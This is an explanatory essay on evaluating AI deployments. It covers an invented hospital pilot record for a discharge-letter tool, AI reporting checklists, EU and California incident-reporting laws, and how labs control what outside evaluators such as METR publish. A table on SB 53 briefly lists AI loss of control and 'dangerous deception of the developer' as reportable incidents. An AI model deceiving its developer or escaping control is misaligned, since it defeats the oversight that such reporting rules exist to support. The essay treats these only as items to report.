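The record below combines these practices. It describes an invented pilot of the discharge-letter tool in one hospital. The hospital publishes the first part of the record a month before the pilot starts.

| Before the pilot (published 2 February 2026) | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and model | Discharge-letter drafter, model version 3.1 |
| Site and dates | One hospital, 1 March to 31 May 2026 |
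| Participants | 60 doctors who applied; a lottery gives 30 a licence |
| Comparison | The other 30 doctors, using the existing template |
| Main measure | Minutes from opening a letter to signing it, from the system's log |
| Target | At least 4 minutes saved per letter |
| Safety measure | Medicine-list errors in 400 signed letters from each group, which a pharmacist checks without knowing the group |
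| Stopping rule | Stop after two signed letters with a potentially fatal error; otherwise no early end and no extension |
| Money and review | Vendor lends the licences, hospital pays for the checks; vendor has 14 days to request redactions |
| Report due | 31 August 2026, whatever the result |

| After the pilot (published 20 August 2026) | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Ended on the planned date; hospital did not buy the tool |
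| Main result | 14 minutes per letter with a licence, 17 without; 3 saved (95% confidence interval 1 to 5) |
| By model version | 4 minutes saved with version 3.1; 2 saved with version 3.2, from 16 April |
| Medicine-list errors | 20 in 400 letters with a licence, 12 in 400 without |
| Known harm to patients | None in 4,200 letters with a licence, none in 4,000 without |
| Dropouts | 8 of the 30 licence holders stopped using the tool; the results include all 30 |
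| Changes to the plan | Vendor replaced the model halfway through |
| Redactions | One: the price per licence |
| Reason for ending | Saving below target; possible increase in errors |

The vendor could have written an accurate success story about this pilot. In the first six weeks, doctors saved four minutes a letter, no patient came to any known harm, and 22 of the 30 doctors were still using the tool at the end.

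A reader of the record would notice that the saving halved after the vendor changed the model. The new version may have been worse, the doctors' enthusiasm may have worn off, or the change may have been due to chance. The error rate was two percentage points higher with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 points lower to 4.7 points higher. By the rule of three, no reported harm in 4,200 letters is compatible with harm in up to about one letter in 1,400, even assuming that the hospital would have heard about every case.

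Readers can also use the record to disagree with the hospital. Another hospital satisfied with two minutes a letter might buy the tool if it first checked the medicine lists in a larger sample.

### Reporting guidelines and how well authors follow them

Medical researchers already have checklists for much of this. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies of AI tools with real patients, so it is the closest match to a pilot. Its items include changes to the system during the study, errors and malfunctions, and how far users agreed with the tool. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including the version of the algorithm and an analysis of its errors. TRIPOD+AI (2024) has 27 items for studies that build or test prediction tools, such as Epic's sepsis model.

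Martindale and colleagues (2024) checked 65 randomised trials of AI against CONSORT-AI. The median trial covered 90% of the items, although only ten articles mentioned the checklist and only three of 52 journals endorsed or required it. Articles often left out items including the algorithm's version, so readers of an otherwise well-reported trial may not know which system it tested. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) found much worse reporting for machine learning prediction models, with the median article covering 39% of the items in the previous edition of TRIPOD.

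A checklist can improve an article only if someone writes the article, and no journal editor holds vendors' customer stories to these standards.

The Magenta Book, the UK Treasury's manual on evaluation, advises officials to plan an evaluation while they are still designing a policy, and it has a supplement on AI. The Cabinet Office runs a registry where departments list planned and finished evaluations, so a pilot that nobody plans to evaluate would not appear there. Under a separate protocol, government researchers should publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final report. The 18-month wait for the business department's Redbox evaluation may not have broken that rule, because the 12 weeks begin only when officials agree that the report is final.

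In *Whitehall and AI*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Aiyar-Majeed and Gill identified two problems that guidance alone does not solve: it was unclear who would evaluate AI pilots and decide which to expand, and departments had no consistent measure of success.

### What incident laws require

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 oblige companies to report some failures, but to officials rather than the public.

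| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU AI Act, most capable general models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The system's provider | The model's provider | Developers of the largest models |
| What they report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same kinds of serious incident | Mainly catastrophic harm, injuries from loss of control or stolen models, and dangerous deception of the developer |
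| Deadline | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest harms | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The duty for general models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. The duty for high-risk systems was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules it depends on until as late as December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

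Neither law would help a hospital much in choosing a discharge-letter tool. SB 53 covers catastrophes and loss of control, so it would not apply if a wrong medicine list killed a patient. The EU duty would apply only if the tool counted as high-risk, and for medical devices most incident reports go through device law instead. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Neither law requires companies to report how often people used the system, so even a regulator with every report could not calculate a failure rate.

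### Who decides what evaluators may publish

Staff at AI companies use new models before anyone else, and outsiders learn how well the models work there largely from the company or from evaluators it gives access. The evaluators' contracts therefore help determine which failures the public hears about.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Until recently, testers had to get written approval before publishing anything, and the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several critical assessments did appear, but readers could not have known whether others had failed to get approval.

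In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies sought significant control over publication in private talks, because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Reuters relied on two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

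Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the publication terms. OpenAI announced arrangements with four organisations in November. Two of them have explained their terms in some detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

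| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI, Transluce and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed scope; six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo's team of six |
| Veto over findings | None | None over the assessors' conclusions |
| Redaction | Within categories set beforehand; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Intellectual property and other confidential information, at OpenAI's request |
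| May evaluators disclose the effect of redactions? | Yes | Yes |

The terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also let the company ask assessors to delay publication. By the time a delayed report appears, a newer model may have replaced the one it covers.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access as its work proceeds and will publish what OpenAI refused.

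Two of the restrictions could produce their own selection effects. One bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI keeps a model back because it behaves badly, the results for that model will stay private, and readers could see results only for models considered safe enough to release.

The other restriction concerns what staff tell the evaluators. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing rumours as fact. But engineers often know about failures that nobody has written down, and OpenAI can keep such a failure out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined, and OpenAI cannot redact a finding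 merely because it is unfavourable.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, the dispute goes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted report, so someone other than the managers has a full account. But neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's require someone outside the company to settle disputes over confidentiality.

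### What Anthropic redacted

In November METR published its first results under the new arrangement, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with an account of the redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

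Even with redactions, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included an unwelcome conclusion. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between what Anthropic wrote publicly and privately. In its public August report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that it had plausibly exceeded that factor overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out a doubt that most readers would have wanted to know about. Outsiders learned of the doubt because someone independent had read both versions.

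Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had warned in September that nobody can develop safety standards based on opaque judgement. Disclosing the redactions lets readers see how much they are taking on trust, but it does not replace the evidence. Organisations reporting on ordinary deployments seldom need to withhold so much. A hospital, for example, can publish how many medicine lists were wrong without revealing how the model works.

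### Assessors paid by the firms they assess

An assessor that depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. Paying regardless of results removes the most direct pressure, but an assessor may still worry about losing the next contract.

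Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a second commercial interest in the technology's reputation. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government money. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators.

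Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing, approves the staff it sends and decides whether to invite it back.

The best evidence on pooled funding comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed this for a random half of the factories in their experiment by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less afterwards. The experiment made these changes together, so the effect of central funding alone is unknown. A group of hospitals could copy the whole system by paying jointly for evaluations,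 assigning evaluators at random and rechecking some of the results.

### Objections to keeping such records

Most of the one-page record is quick to fill in, but measurement takes longer. If the pharmacist in the invented pilot needs five minutes per letter, checking 800 letters takes 67 hours, nearly two weeks of work. That check is worth doing before a hospital buys licences for every doctor. For ten people trying a meeting summariser, a few lines on what they tried, for how long and why they stopped would be enough.

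Confidentiality justifies fewer omissions than vendors sometimes suggest. The invented vendor withheld its price, but readers lost little because they could see it was missing. Patients' details and security weaknesses need protection, but this seldom requires hiding the number of failures. Very small counts are an exception, since a single harmed patient in a named ward may be easy to identify.

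A team can game a registered pilot by registering late, describing its main measure so vaguely that almost any result fits, or listing twenty measures and featuring the best. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine reported their measures exactly as planned. Registration did not prevent the changes in the other 58, but it made them visible. Requiring each AI pilot to name one main measure, and date-stamping its registration automatically, would close the easiest loopholes.

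Officials might also try fewer things if every failure went on a public list. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill argue that some pilots will inevitably fail and that officials and politicians must tolerate this, but opposition politicians may cite the failures as examples of waste. The size of this effect on experimentation is unknown. Departments could reduce the risk by registering only tools that affect real work or real people. They could also state beforehand which decision each pilot will inform, so that a pilot that gives good reasons not to buy a tool counts as a success.

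The most serious worry is that people will not fill in the register. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* concedes that a system nobody uses would solve nothing. US law requires sponsors of certain clinical trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of 4,209 such trials had results posted by the deadline and 64% had results posted at all. Regulators could have fined sponsors for noncompliance but had not.

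People do register when something they want depends on it. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) reported that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from 13,153 to 22,714 between May and October 2005, as leading medical journals began to refuse unregistered trials. A finance ministry could refuse to fund the expansion of any pilot that had not been registered, and hospitals could make registration a condition of their contracts with vendors. The ministry's rule would miss pilots that end without a request for more money, so departments should also have to register before the first payment. Even a register with half its fields blank would be useful, because readers could count how many were missing.

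### Questions to ask about any case study

A buyer or official can ask the same questions about a success story and a report of failure. If there is time for only one question, it should be the first.

1. How many sites or teams started using the tool, and what happened to each of them?
2. Did anyone commit to publishing before the results were known, and who chose this case?
3. What was the main measure, when did the organisation choose it, and what did the other measures show?
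4. What did people use before, and would a simpler alternative have done as well?
5. How did users get access, how many stopped, and do the figures include them?
6. How many errors were there in how many tasks, who looked for them, and how serious was the worst?
7. Which model version produced the results, and is it the one on offer now?
8. Is the tool still in use for the same work, and when did someone last check?
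9. If the organisation stopped using it, was the reason its performance, its price, a better product or something unrelated?
10. Who paid for the evaluation, who could remove or delay parts of it, and what did they remove?
11. What did this site have, in staff, records or help from the vendor, that yours lacks?
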